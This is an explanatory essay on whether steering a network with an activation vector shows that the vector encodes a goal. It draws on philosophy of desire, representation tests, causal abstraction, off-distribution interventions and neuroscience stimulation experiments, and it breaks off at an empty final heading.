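# Whether steering a policy with an activation vector shows that the vector encodes a goal

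## Steering, goals and the disputed inference

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior without retraining it. A researcher adds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, to the network's internal state while it runs, which changes the output. For example, a game-playing agent may head for a different square, or a language model may give a different kind of answer. The technique takes little compute and has spread quickly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 130 papers to survey activation steering and closely related techniques.

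Some researchers argue that if adding a vector sends an agent somewhere new, the vector must encode a goal. Others reply that changing almost anything upstream of the agent's actions, including what it perceives, would redirect it. The answer matters for safety. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside a network because understanding a system's goals could help predict its behaviour in new situations. A vector that altered only the system's perception of its surroundings would not provide that understanding.

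### How steering works

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to its choice of action. In the cases discussed here, the policy is a trained neural network, which takes in an observation as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, usually followed by a simple operation, and the result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every new observation. The last layer gives each available action a score.

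The network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million parameters, and one layer about halfway through it has 32,768 activations. A language model is also a policy if we treat the text so far as the observation and the next word or piece of a word as the action.

A made-up network with only two units in its middle layer is enough to show the arithmetic. It controls a robot at a T-junction. Call the two activations *a* and *b*, and let the last layer compute these scores:

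- left = 2*a* + *b*
- right = *a* + 3*b*

The robot turns whichever way scores higher, so it goes left exactly when *a* − 2*b* is above zero. With a charging station visible down the left arm, the network's activations are (4, 1), which gives 4 − 2 = 2, and the robot turns left. At the same junction with no station, they are (1, 2), which gives 1 − 4 = −3, and it turns right. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the activation vector, (3, −1).

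To steer the robot, the researcher adds the vector to its activations during a run on a new observation. Suppose another junction, again with no station, produces the activations (2, 3). Without the vector, the margin is 2 − 6 = −4 and the robot turns right. With the vector added, the activations become (5, 2), the margin becomes 5 − 4 = 1, and the robot turns left, although the corridor and the weights are the same. If the researcher first multiplies the vector by a coefficient α, the margin is −4 + 5α. The robot then turns left once α passes 0.8, and a negative α makes it turn right by a wider margin.

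The same method works with thousands of units. If *h* is the activations at some layer and *v* is the vector, steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* and lets the rest of the computation run. Researchers often average over many runs before subtracting, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls difference-in-means. To get a vector for honesty, for instance, they can take the difference between a language model's average activations on prompts that tell it to be honest and on prompts that tell it to lie. They can also set chosen activations by hand, without subtracting.

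The subtraction keeps whatever differed between the runs, which may not match the researcher's name for the vector. Wehner and colleagues include behaviours, tasks, entities, personality traits and pieces of knowledge among the things that people steer, and a piece of knowledge is hardly a goal. So knowing how a vector was made is not enough to tell whether it relates to a system's goals or to its beliefs.

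### Belief and desire

Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a goal, but a common starting point is the distinction between beliefs and desires. On this view, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how the agent is to make them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies this distinction to artificial systems. Since both states are representations, they must differ in their functional role, which is what typically causes them and what they typically cause.

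The most widely held account of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), explains desire by its role in action. In the version that the philosopher Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) helped make standard, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Belief is included because a cruder version, which equates desiring an outcome with a disposition to act so as to bring it about, would count a person who tends to stutter as wanting to stutter. A desire therefore never selects an action without a belief. Someone who wants a mango goes to the fridge if they think there is one in it and to the shop if they think there isn't, though the desire is the same in both cases.

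Even this version has trouble with a case from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault. The belief makes the player so nervous that they serve that way and double-fault, although they did not want to. Some philosophers answer that a desire must have the function of producing its outcome, and that the player's belief does not have that function.

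Smith also relied on an older idea, direction of fit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in the man's shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, since they should change when they don't match the world, and desires are like the list. Smith held that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and that to be in such a state is to desire. On his view, claiming that a vector encodes a goal means claiming that it encodes a desire.

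In a 1994 book, Smith turned the metaphor into a causal claim. Very roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and move the person to make it so. For example, someone who believes the kettle is full will tend to drop that belief on seeing that it is empty, while someone who wants it full will tend to keep wanting that and fill it.

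Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, deny that Smith's contrast can define belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan who wants the 49ers to do well stops wanting it once they start to lose. The natural repair is to require that the person accept the perception as accurate, but accepting it is already a belief, so the definition of belief would be circular. This is a serious problem for an account of what beliefs and desires are. It is less serious if the contrast is used only as a guide to which of the two a state more resembles, and the judgment doesn't rest on a single reaction.

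Action-based accounts of desire also have rivals. On pleasure-based theories, to desire that something be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an experimenter would need to ask whether the network has anything like pleasure. On the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. An experiment that leaves the network's weights fixed gives little information about what drives its learning. Steering experiments measure where agents go and what models choose, so they bear most directly on the action-based account.

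### From steering to goals

The reasoning from a steering result to a goal has three steps:

1. Adding the vector changes which outcome the agent pursues.
2. So the vector causes the pursuit of that outcome.
3. So the vector encodes the goal of bringing that outcome about.

The opening observation is seldom in doubt, although "pursues" slightly overstates it. Researchers record only that the agent ended up somewhere else, or that the model's answers changed.

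The causal claim is also well supported. List counts a mental state as the difference-making cause of an action when the agent would not have acted that way without the state but would do so with it in other similar circumstances. A researcher can check the counterparts of both conditions by running the same network on the same input with and without the vector, then repeating the comparison on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws roughly this conclusion and no stronger one, treating a consistent effect on a behaviour as evidence that the corresponding representation causally influences it.

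The dispute is over the move from "causes the pursuit" to "encodes the goal". Mini and colleagues made that move when they described their vectors as "goal-modifying" and their edits as working through the network's "internal motivational API", that is, a set of controls over what moves it to act. More generally, Wehner and colleagues hold that a successful steering experiment can make researchers more confident that they have found the right representation for a concept. It can, a little. Had steering failed, the idea that the vector encodes the goal would have been in some trouble. But rival ideas predict the success just as well. Stampe's tennis player shows how wide the gap is. Put the nervous belief into the player's head and the serve goes wrong, so the belief causes the double fault. The belief is even *about* a double fault. The player still wants the serve to land in. (What it takes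 for a vector to represent anything at all is a further matter, with criteria of its own.)

The inference from steering to goals is easier to make because "goal" has two meanings. It can mean what an agent is trying to achieve, or the place where a prize is located, such as the goal square of a maze. A vector might encode the position of that square without showing whether the agent is trying to reach it.

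A successful steering experiment also does not always show which aim the vector serves. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian deontology, on which the rule behind an act makes it right or wrong, and another for act utilitarianism, on which only the resulting welfare counts. Prompting a model to adopt one theory raised its score for that theory and lowered its score for the other, but steering with either vector moved both scores alike. Someone who tested only the Kantian vector and measured only the Kantian score could easily have concluded that the vector was specific to Kantian ethics.

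### Three readings of a steering result

A person may get up from a desk and walk to the kitchen because they have grown hungrier, because they are no hungrier but wrongly think there is cake there, or because somebody else is moving their legs.

On the **desire reading** of a steering result, which corresponds to the hunger, the vector steers by changing what the system is trying to bring about, or how strongly. On the **world-model reading**, which corresponds to the imaginary cake, the vector steers by changing what the system takes to be true, including what it perceives. On the **command reading**, which corresponds to the moved legs, the vector triggers an output directly, without changing what the system takes to be true or what it pursues.

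A person might walk to the kitchen because they are unusually hungry or because they mistakenly believe there is cake there, and the walk alone doesn't show which. Suppose that the pull of the kitchen equals the person's hunger multiplied by the probability they assign to finding food there, and that they get up when the pull exceeds 2. With hunger at 5 and the probability at 0.2, the pull is 1 and they stay seated. Tripling either the hunger (15 × 0.2) or the probability (5 × 0.6) raises the pull to 3, so they get up in both cases. Other behaviour can distinguish the two. For instance, extra hunger makes the person more likely to accept a biscuit offered at their desk, but the belief about cake does not.

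The same applies to the robot at the junction. Adding (3, −1) turns it left whether its units register a charging station on the left, register how badly the robot needs charge, or only drive the wheels.

Recent experiments give reason to take the command reading seriously, though it may look the most contrived of the three. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal record of this bit and left the written text alone. The model then applied the next move to the flipped state in 80% of test cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for control edits of the same kind. When they changed the upcoming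 move, the answer changed to match. One would expect this if the edit had changed the state the model was computing from, and it is hard to reconcile with an edit that merely pushed out a fixed answer.

An ordinary steering vector, built by averaging activations over many examples, did nearly as well on the first version, succeeding on 64% of held-out cases. Only about 6 to 13% of its energy (a measure of its size) lay in the part of the internal state that held the bit, so the two interventions had similar results but made largely different changes inside the network.

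Shih and colleagues then tested steering on more common language tasks. The vector that worked for turning present-tense verbs into the past was 77 times as large as the typical change the task itself produces at that layer, and the one for English-to-Spanish translation was 26 times as large. When scaled down to natural size, the vectors did almost nothing. Vectors that large probably push the network into an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no ordinary input would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally makes choices.

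These were two selected settings, and neither involved an agent trying to reach a destination. Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that, in the state-tracking task, later layers may convert the steering vector's effect into the stored bit. The results therefore show that a vector can produce the right output without directly writing the internal state that normally leads to it, but they do not establish the command reading, even for these vectors. A single vector might also fit more than one reading. It might strengthen a goal and alter perception at the same time, or alter perception at a small coefficient and directly drive the action at a large one.

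## What an intervention shows about what a vector represents

A steering experiment is good evidence about causes. On the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward defended in a 2003 book, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that bears on the second, would change the second. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the needle does not cause storms, even though it reliably falls before them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply this account to neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their view, explaining an outcome means finding what made the difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and gaining some control over it. A steering experiment lets researchers do all three for a change in an agent's route.

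But many things count as causes of an agent's behavior. Suppose a network moves an agent through a maze, which it sees as an image, and has learned to go to a piece of cheese. If a researcher paints over the cheese in the image, the agent goes somewhere else. By Woodward's test, the yellow pixels are a cause of its route, and so are the pixels that make up the walls, but nobody concludes that the pixels encode a desire for cheese. The evidence about a steering vector has the same form, since a researcher changes something and the agent goes elsewhere. Showing that a vector influences the agent is therefore not enough to show that it represents the cheese, let alone a goal of reaching it.

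### Three tests for representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding uses the word more strictly in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as components of many theories of representation, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

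A researcher can test whether activations carry information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations at some layer. For the maze agent, a probe might predict which square holds the cheese. If the probe does well on mazes it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about where the cheese is, but the rest of the network may not use it.

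The test for use is an intervention that Harding calls *ablate*, which edits the activations so that probes become less certain about the property while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the system was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% chance of coming next and "are" 1%. If the activations represented whether the subject is singular, ablating that information should bring the two words to about 50% each. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it might do worse at its task, but it would still be treating the subject as singular.

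To test for misrepresentation, the researcher uses *modify*, which changes the activations to push the probes' predictions towards a chosen value, or its special case *correct*, which pushes them towards the true value. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Someone attributes the error to the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, correcting the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

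In practice, it is hard to edit one property without disturbing others, because the same activations can carry information about many properties. Harding recommends checking the edit's effect on every property that figures in a plausible rival explanation and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Sometimes no edit will separate two properties, and then it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. This is a danger in maze experiments because a competent agent is nearly always heading for the cheese, so researchers need mazes in which the agent's destination and the cheese's location differ.

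Adding a steering vector resembles *modify* without these checks. The averaged vector that Shih and colleagues tested would probably not make a clean edit, since most of it lay outside the part of the internal state that held the bit.

Harding's criteria do exclude many causes of an agent's route. A unit that has the same activation on every input carries no information about the cheese, even if changing it would always send the agent left. Information that a probe can read but later layers ignore fails the test for use. Random damage to a layer may redirect the agent, but seldom in a way that has anything to do with cheese. The pixels are a more interesting case, because they do carry information about the cheese, and the network uses it. What they cannot do is misrepresent the image, since they *are* the image. Once the researcher has painted out the cheese, the image contains no cheese,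 and an agent that acts accordingly is making no mistake. (If the property belonged to a physical maze seen through a camera, the image could be wrong about it, and the pixels would be harder to exclude.)

A perceptual feature inside the network passes all three tests. If some units register where the cheese is, their activations vary with its position, and blurring them makes the agent wander. Setting them to the wrong corner sends the agent there, and correcting them brings it back. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a real example, a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers found that a probe could read the board from the network's activations. When they edited this record of the board so that a black piece registered as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece on that square.

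The criteria fit perception better than they fit desire. Harding counts an activation as mistaken when it leads the system to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. A desire for cheese is not mistaken just because there is no cheese. But a state that guides what an agent pursues can still meet the criteria if the input sets the target. If someone tells a robot to fetch a cup, the robot's record of the instruction carries information, guides its behaviour and could wrongly register a plate. So a vector that meets the criteria could be part of how the agent represents its surroundings or part of its record of what to pursue.

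### Matching a whole algorithm

Geiger and colleagues test a whole algorithm at once, while Harding tests one property at a time. They describe the algorithm as a set of variables and rules for how each depends on the others. A mapping translates the network's activations into values of those variables, and edits to the network into edits to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if editing the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the edit and running the algorithm with it. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm only if such a mapping exists.

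One of their examples is a task with two pairs of pictures, in which the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A candidate algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, then whether those two results agree. A researcher can test whether the network implements this algorithm by resampling. Given two identical diamonds and two identical faces, the network answers "yes". The researcher then replaces the activations that supposedly hold the result for the faces with those from a run in which the faces differed. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer "no". Earlier experiments by Geiger and others found this algorithm in a trained network, but they had to look for directions spread across many units, because no separate groups of units held the intermediate results.

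This is a stricter test than steering, because the edit must have the right effect in combination with whatever else the network is computing. For the maze agent, a researcher could write an algorithm with one variable for where the cheese is and another for how much the agent wants it, then check whether editing each one has the effect the algorithm predicts.

If the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, a match is too easy to find. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under modest conditions, some such mapping will match a network that solves a task to *any* algorithm that solves it. Geiger and colleagues reply that a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. A child who has learned the general algorithm from shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, should also succeed with shapes and arrows. A mapping contrived to fit the original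 pictures gives no reason to expect that. By the same standard, a variable is worth calling "how much the agent wants cheese" if that label predicts what the agent will do in situations other than the one where the researcher found it.

### Activations that no ordinary input produces

All of these tests rely on edits, which can produce off-distribution activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this can mislead. A circuit sorts inputs into classes A and B. Four activations feed three hidden units, each of which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The circuit classifies an input as A if the hidden units' outputs add up to more than zero.

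Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). On these inputs, the output depends only on the first two hidden units. The third hidden unit adds the first two activations and subtracts the other two, and it never gets above zero. The steering vector is the average activation for A minus the average for B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

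Adding the vector to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the circuit answers A. The two hidden units that normally signal A are both at zero, so the answer comes entirely from the third, whose total is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. With the second B input, the vector works through the first hidden unit, one of the two that normally signal A. Someone who saw only the outputs would count two successes without knowing that the vector had worked in two different ways. When Grant and colleagues moved the first edited activation back into the range of natural A activations, the circuit no longer answered A.

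They also extended the circuit to show that an edit that looks harmless in one context can flip the answer to a third class in another. The worry extends beyond toy circuits to language models. Grant and colleagues examined three common ways of editing these models, one of which adds an average difference in activations, as steering does. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the edits had the intended effects on behaviour.

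Some experiments that push activations outside their usual range are still reliable. If later layers don't respond to the direction in which an activation has strayed, the straying doesn't affect the output. How much the problem matters also depends on the claim. In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a computational pathway that does X" with finding "the" pathway that does X. A researcher who only wants to redirect an agent needs *a* pathway. The claim that a vector encodes the agent's goal is much more vulnerable to this problem, because it is about the pathway the agent ordinarily uses to reach its destination.

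Resampling can still create a combination of values that the network has never produced, even though the network has produced each value separately. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Grant and colleagues prove that some such combinations fall outside for almost any shape the natural activations might form.

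Grant and colleagues' remedy is to find the edit by training, with a penalty for moving too far from natural activations that have the desired properties. In a simulated task, this cut the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still worked more than 99% of the time, about as often as before. The trained edits also carried over better to classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues caution that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of activating a silent pathway but does not remove it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

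Even a flawless edit would not settle whether the vector encodes a goal. Suppose an edit puts the maze network into exactly the state it would be in if the cheese were in another corner. The edit then works through the network's ordinary computations, but we would expect the same of an edit to the network's perception of where the cheese is.

### Content and attitude

A propositional attitude, in Chalmers's terms, is a stance that a system takes towards a proposition, such as believing, wanting or supposing. Different attitudes can have the same content. If the proposition is that the agent has reached the cheese, an agent that believes it to be true will stop, while an agent that wants it to be true will keep going until it is.

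Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70. The heating comes on when the reading is below the setting. If both are at 70, the heating is off, and someone can start it by holding ice against the sensor or by turning up the dial. The reading and the setting are both about the temperature of the same room and control the same switch, but they differ in their direction of fit.

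Harding's tests can identify what a state is about, but not whether it is a goal or a belief. The ordinary reasoning behind steering has the same limit. If amplifying a unit makes a system seek out cats, Chalmers counts this as some evidence that the unit represents cats. That seems right, but the system might seek them out because it now wants cats more or because it now registers one nearby.

The standard tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, don't establish whether a vector encodes a goal either. To train a probe, a researcher needs the right answer for each input, such as the square where the cheese is. Researchers usually have no independent record of an agent's goals to train against, and Chalmers doubts that probing extends to goals in any obvious way. A sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a network's activations as a short list of active features, doesn't need such answers, but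 it can still be unclear what a feature represents. Researchers who applied one to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 found a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, the feature might correspond to a habit of flattery, to the concept of flattery or to an explicit goal of flattering, and the results don't show which.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise distinguish believing that a house is on fire from intending to set it on fire, and say that how AI systems might realise such differences is under-investigated. Chalmers answers the objection that neural networks have no beliefs or desires by defining looser counterparts, such as models and goals, that don't require a mind. These seem to be enough for the present dispute, since the thermostat's reading and setting play different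 roles whether or not it has a mind.

### One effect, several explanations

A small model extends the earlier example of hunger and imaginary cake to all three readings of a steering result. Let the probability that the agent goes to the cheese be

P(go to cheese) = σ(*p*·*u* − *c*)

Here *p* is the probability the agent assigns to the cheese being there, *u* is the weight it puts on getting cheese, and *c* is how strongly the alternative attracts it. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, more for positive numbers and less for negative ones.

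Suppose that *p* = 0.95, *u* = 4 and *c* = 3. A researcher now adds a vector, and the agent almost stops going to the cheese. Three different edits would produce this result:

| What the vector does | *p* | *u* | Value inside σ | P(go to cheese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no vector) | 0.95 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Cuts the credence | 0.05 | 4 | −2.8 | 0.06 |
| Cuts the weight on cheese | 0.95 | 0.21 | −2.8 | 0.06 |
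| Subtracts 3.6 just before the choice | 0.95 | 4 | −2.8 | 0.06 |

The last three rows correspond to the world-model, desire and command readings. Repeating the experiment would make the estimate of 0.06 more precise, but it would not help distinguish these readings. The edits differ in their effects on other choices, so a wider set of experiments can help if the researcher makes some assumptions about how the agent chooses.

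*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that assumptions are needed. It divides an agent into a reward function, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. In the maze, reducing the credence would therefore change the planner, while reducing the weight on cheese would change the reward function.

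Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. Three absurd accounts therefore fit any agent. The agent might want nothing and act as it does regardless, want exactly what it does at each moment and be perfectly rational, or hate everything it does and be perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option.

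Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity favours these absurd accounts. Any complete account of an agent must contain enough information to reproduce its policy, and the absurd accounts add almost nothing to that. A sensible account of a person is probably more complex, because it must also specify how anchoring, overconfidence and many other biases distort their choices. They prove the claim about absurd accounts for suitable programming languages and argue informally for the one about sensible accounts. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the absurd accounts fit whatever it does there. It does help to add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

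The formula for the maze agent relies on assumptions of this kind. One is that the agent is drawn to cheese in proportion to the probability it assigns to the cheese being there. Without this assumption, someone could always insist that an agent that avoids cheese everywhere still values it but plans badly whenever cheese is involved.

Later work studies how much remains uncertain under such assumptions. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses how ambiguous the reward function remains under the most common models of how behaviour depends on reward, and how far an agent can depart from each model before the inference fails. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to the agent's world model, which behaviour also only partly reveals.

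Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only the policy, whereas a researcher who steers a network can see every activation. The blog post *Learning human preferences* calls knowledge of an agent's inputs and outputs "black-box" and knowledge of its internal mechanisms "white-box". It calls knowledge "structured white-box" if one can also label parts of the mechanism as beliefs or preferences. White-box access does not supply these labels. Suppose a researcher inspects the maze network and finds that it multiplies two numbers, 0.95 and 4. Since *p*·*u* equals *u*·*p*, the multiplication does not reveal which number is the credence.

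The rest of the network might show which number is a credence and which is a weight. If one number rises when cheese comes into view, falls when the cheese disappears, and also feeds the network's predictions of what it will see next, it is acting as a credence. If the other stays the same whatever the image shows, it looks more like a weight. Access to internals also lets a researcher test the claim that the agent acts as it does regardless of reward, by changing the supposed reward and checking whether the behaviour changes. It does not rule out the reversed account, on which the 4 measures how much the agent hates cheese and the agent seeks out what it hates. Ruling that out requires the very mild normative assumption that agents generally go after what they want.

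A harder problem is that the network may not store credence and weight separately. Training rewards the agent for reaching the cheese, and to do that the agent may only need one number for how attractive each square is. Lowering this number from 3.8 to 0.2 would have the same effect as either edit in the table, and nothing inside the network would determine whether the change was to a belief or a desire.

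## Three experiments in which the role of the altered signal was already known

Neuroscientists have long recorded from brain cells that respond to movement and from cells that become active when an animal lacks food, and they have artificially activated both kinds. Engineers have built a navigating agent with one input for its location and another for its destination, and have changed the destination input. All three interventions changed what the animal or agent did, as steering does. Because researchers already knew a good deal about each signal's role, these cases show how a changed perception, a changed motive and a changed target differ in their other effects.

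### Stimulating neurons that respond to motion

More than 90% of the neurons in MT, a region of the macaque visual cortex, are sensitive to the direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons tend to share a preferred direction, the one that excites them most, so a weak current can excite a group that all respond most to, say, upward motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments that used this layout to change monkeys' judgments about what they saw.

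Each monkey stared at a central point while a patch of flickering dots appeared off to one side. Some of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest jumped at random. The percentage that moved together, called the correlation, set the difficulty of the task. After a second or two the dots vanished and two lights came on, one for each possible direction. The monkey looked at one of the lights to give its answer and got a drink if it was right. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a current of 10 microamps through an electrode in MT for as long as the dots were on the screen. The two possible directions were the preferred direction of the neurons near the electrode and its opposite.

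Newsome and colleagues tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect on the monkeys' choices at 30 of them, and at 29 of those 30 it made the monkeys choose the preferred direction more often.

They measured the size of the effect by working out how much real motion would have produced the same change. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, write out a model for this calculation in a later version of the experiment:

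P(preferred) = σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*C*)

Here σ is the logistic function from the cheese example. *C* is the correlation in percentage points, positive for motion in the preferred direction and negative for the opposite. *S* is 1 on trials with the current and 0 otherwise, and *b*₀ is any standing bias. The current adds *b*₁ to the total and each percentage point of real motion adds *b*₂, so the current has the same effect as *b*₁/*b*₂ percentage points of motion.

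Suppose *b*₀ is 0, *b*₁ is 0.77 and *b*₂ is 0.1. With random dots and no current, the monkey chooses the preferred direction half the time. Turning on the current raises this to 68%, the same as having an extra 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction. If 7.7% of the dots move in the opposite direction while the current is on, the monkey is back to 50%. In two of the actual experiments, the current had the same effect as adding 7.7% correlated dots in one and 20.1% in the other.

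Nobody concludes from this that the monkey has acquired a new goal, such as looking at the upper light, partly because Newsome and colleagues had independent evidence that these neurons supply information about motion. When they destroyed part of MT with a toxin, the monkey needed three to eight times as much correlated motion to judge the direction, but only in the half of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. Its ability to judge the orientation of stationary stripes did not change. They also recorded from 60 neurons during the task and calculated how well an observer could judge the direction from each neuron's firing alone. For 76% of the neurons, the observer's threshold would have been within a factor of two of the monkey's.

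The current also biased choices consistently only when the dots overlapped the part of the visual field to which the stimulated neurons respond. If the current had made the monkey prefer one of the lights, its effect should not have depended on where the dots were. The current was probably not triggering a particular eye movement either, because the eye movements that the monkeys made to reach the lights varied widely between sites, with no systematic relation to any direction of motion.

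### What the monkeys were willing to bet

Fetsch and colleagues also measured the monkeys' confidence. On a random half of the trials, after the dots disappeared, the two monkeys could choose a third target that gave a smaller but guaranteed drink. A correct answer about direction earned a larger drink, while a wrong one earned no drink and led to a wait of five or six seconds. The monkeys chose the guaranteed drink more often when the motion was weak or brief.

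The current made the monkeys take the sure bet less often when the dots moved in the preferred direction, but *more* often when they moved in the opposite direction. This increase is difficult to explain on either the desire reading or the command reading. If the current had made the preferred light attractive in itself, some choices would have moved to that light from the other light and from the sure bet, but the monkeys would have had no reason to switch to the sure bet. If the current had directly triggered a look at the preferred light on some trials, sure bets would have fallen whichever way the dots moved. The increase makes sense if the current acted as evidence, because it would then have counted against the motion on the screen and made the monkeys less sure of their answer.

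Across 63 sites, the shift in sure bets had a correlation of 0.87 with the shift in choices. Fetsch and colleagues also ran 42 sessions in which they added real motion to the display instead of passing a current, and the shifts in choices and sure bets were similar.

The monkeys also kept working for the drink. The researchers scored each answer by how the dots had actually moved, so a monkey that followed the current lost rewards. The monkeys then shifted their choices away from the stimulated direction on all trials, including those without the current. This reduced their errors when the current was on but increased them when it was off. One would expect this from an animal that still wants the drink but does not distinguish trials with misleading evidence from the rest.

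These results also bear on the worry about off-distribution activations. Electrical stimulation produces patterns of brain activity very different from those that vision produces, yet at low currents the monkeys' choices and bets changed almost as if the dots had moved differently. The match was imperfect because the current also made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to real motion. At eight sites, Fetsch and colleagues raised the current tenfold, to 75 microamps, which probably excited neurons with many different preferred directions. The monkeys then judged the motion less accurately and took the sure bet on 49% of trials, compared with 45% without the current. So an unnatural intervention can act like a natural signal at one strength and merely disrupt the system at another. Fetsch and colleagues could tell these effects apart because they compared the current with real motion over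 a range of choices.

### Stimulating hunger neurons

AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, are in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Hormones that signal a shortage of energy make these neurons more active, so it was reasonable to expect that switching them on in a well-fed mouse would make it hungry.

Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, used a virus to give AgRP neurons an engineered receptor, so that an otherwise inactive drug could excite them with little effect on the rest of the brain. The mice had as much food as they wanted, and the researchers gave them the drug during the day, when mice normally eat little. In the first half hour, the mice ate nearly four times as much as controls. The researchers also used a different receptor to suppress the neurons in the evening, when mice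 usually eat most, and the mice ate less.

The mice would also work for food. Krashes and colleagues had trained them to poke their noses into a sensor for a pellet. They then required one poke for the first pellet, four for the second, seven for the third and so on, and recorded the most pokes a mouse would make for a single pellet. Well-fed mice with active AgRP neurons made about as many as they did after 24 hours without food.

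In another test, the researchers took the food away as they gave the drug. The mice became intensely active for hours, digging and returning to the part of the cage where the food had been. When the same mice received the drug with food available, this extra activity disappeared.

A command to chew could explain the eating, but not the nose-poking or the digging. The movements varied with what was available but served the same outcome, as one would expect of a desire. Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found a similarly specific effect with a different group of neurons, which promote thirst. Stimulating them made mice drink more water without eating more food.

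The neurons' natural activity makes the world-model reading unlikely. The behaviour that Krashes and colleagues saw does not rule it out alone, because a mouse that wrongly sensed food nearby might also dig for it, and a mouse that expected the next pellet to be unusually good might work harder for it. But if the neurons registered that food was present, they should become more active when it appeared, and they instead become less active.

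### Hunger neurons that respond to the sight of food

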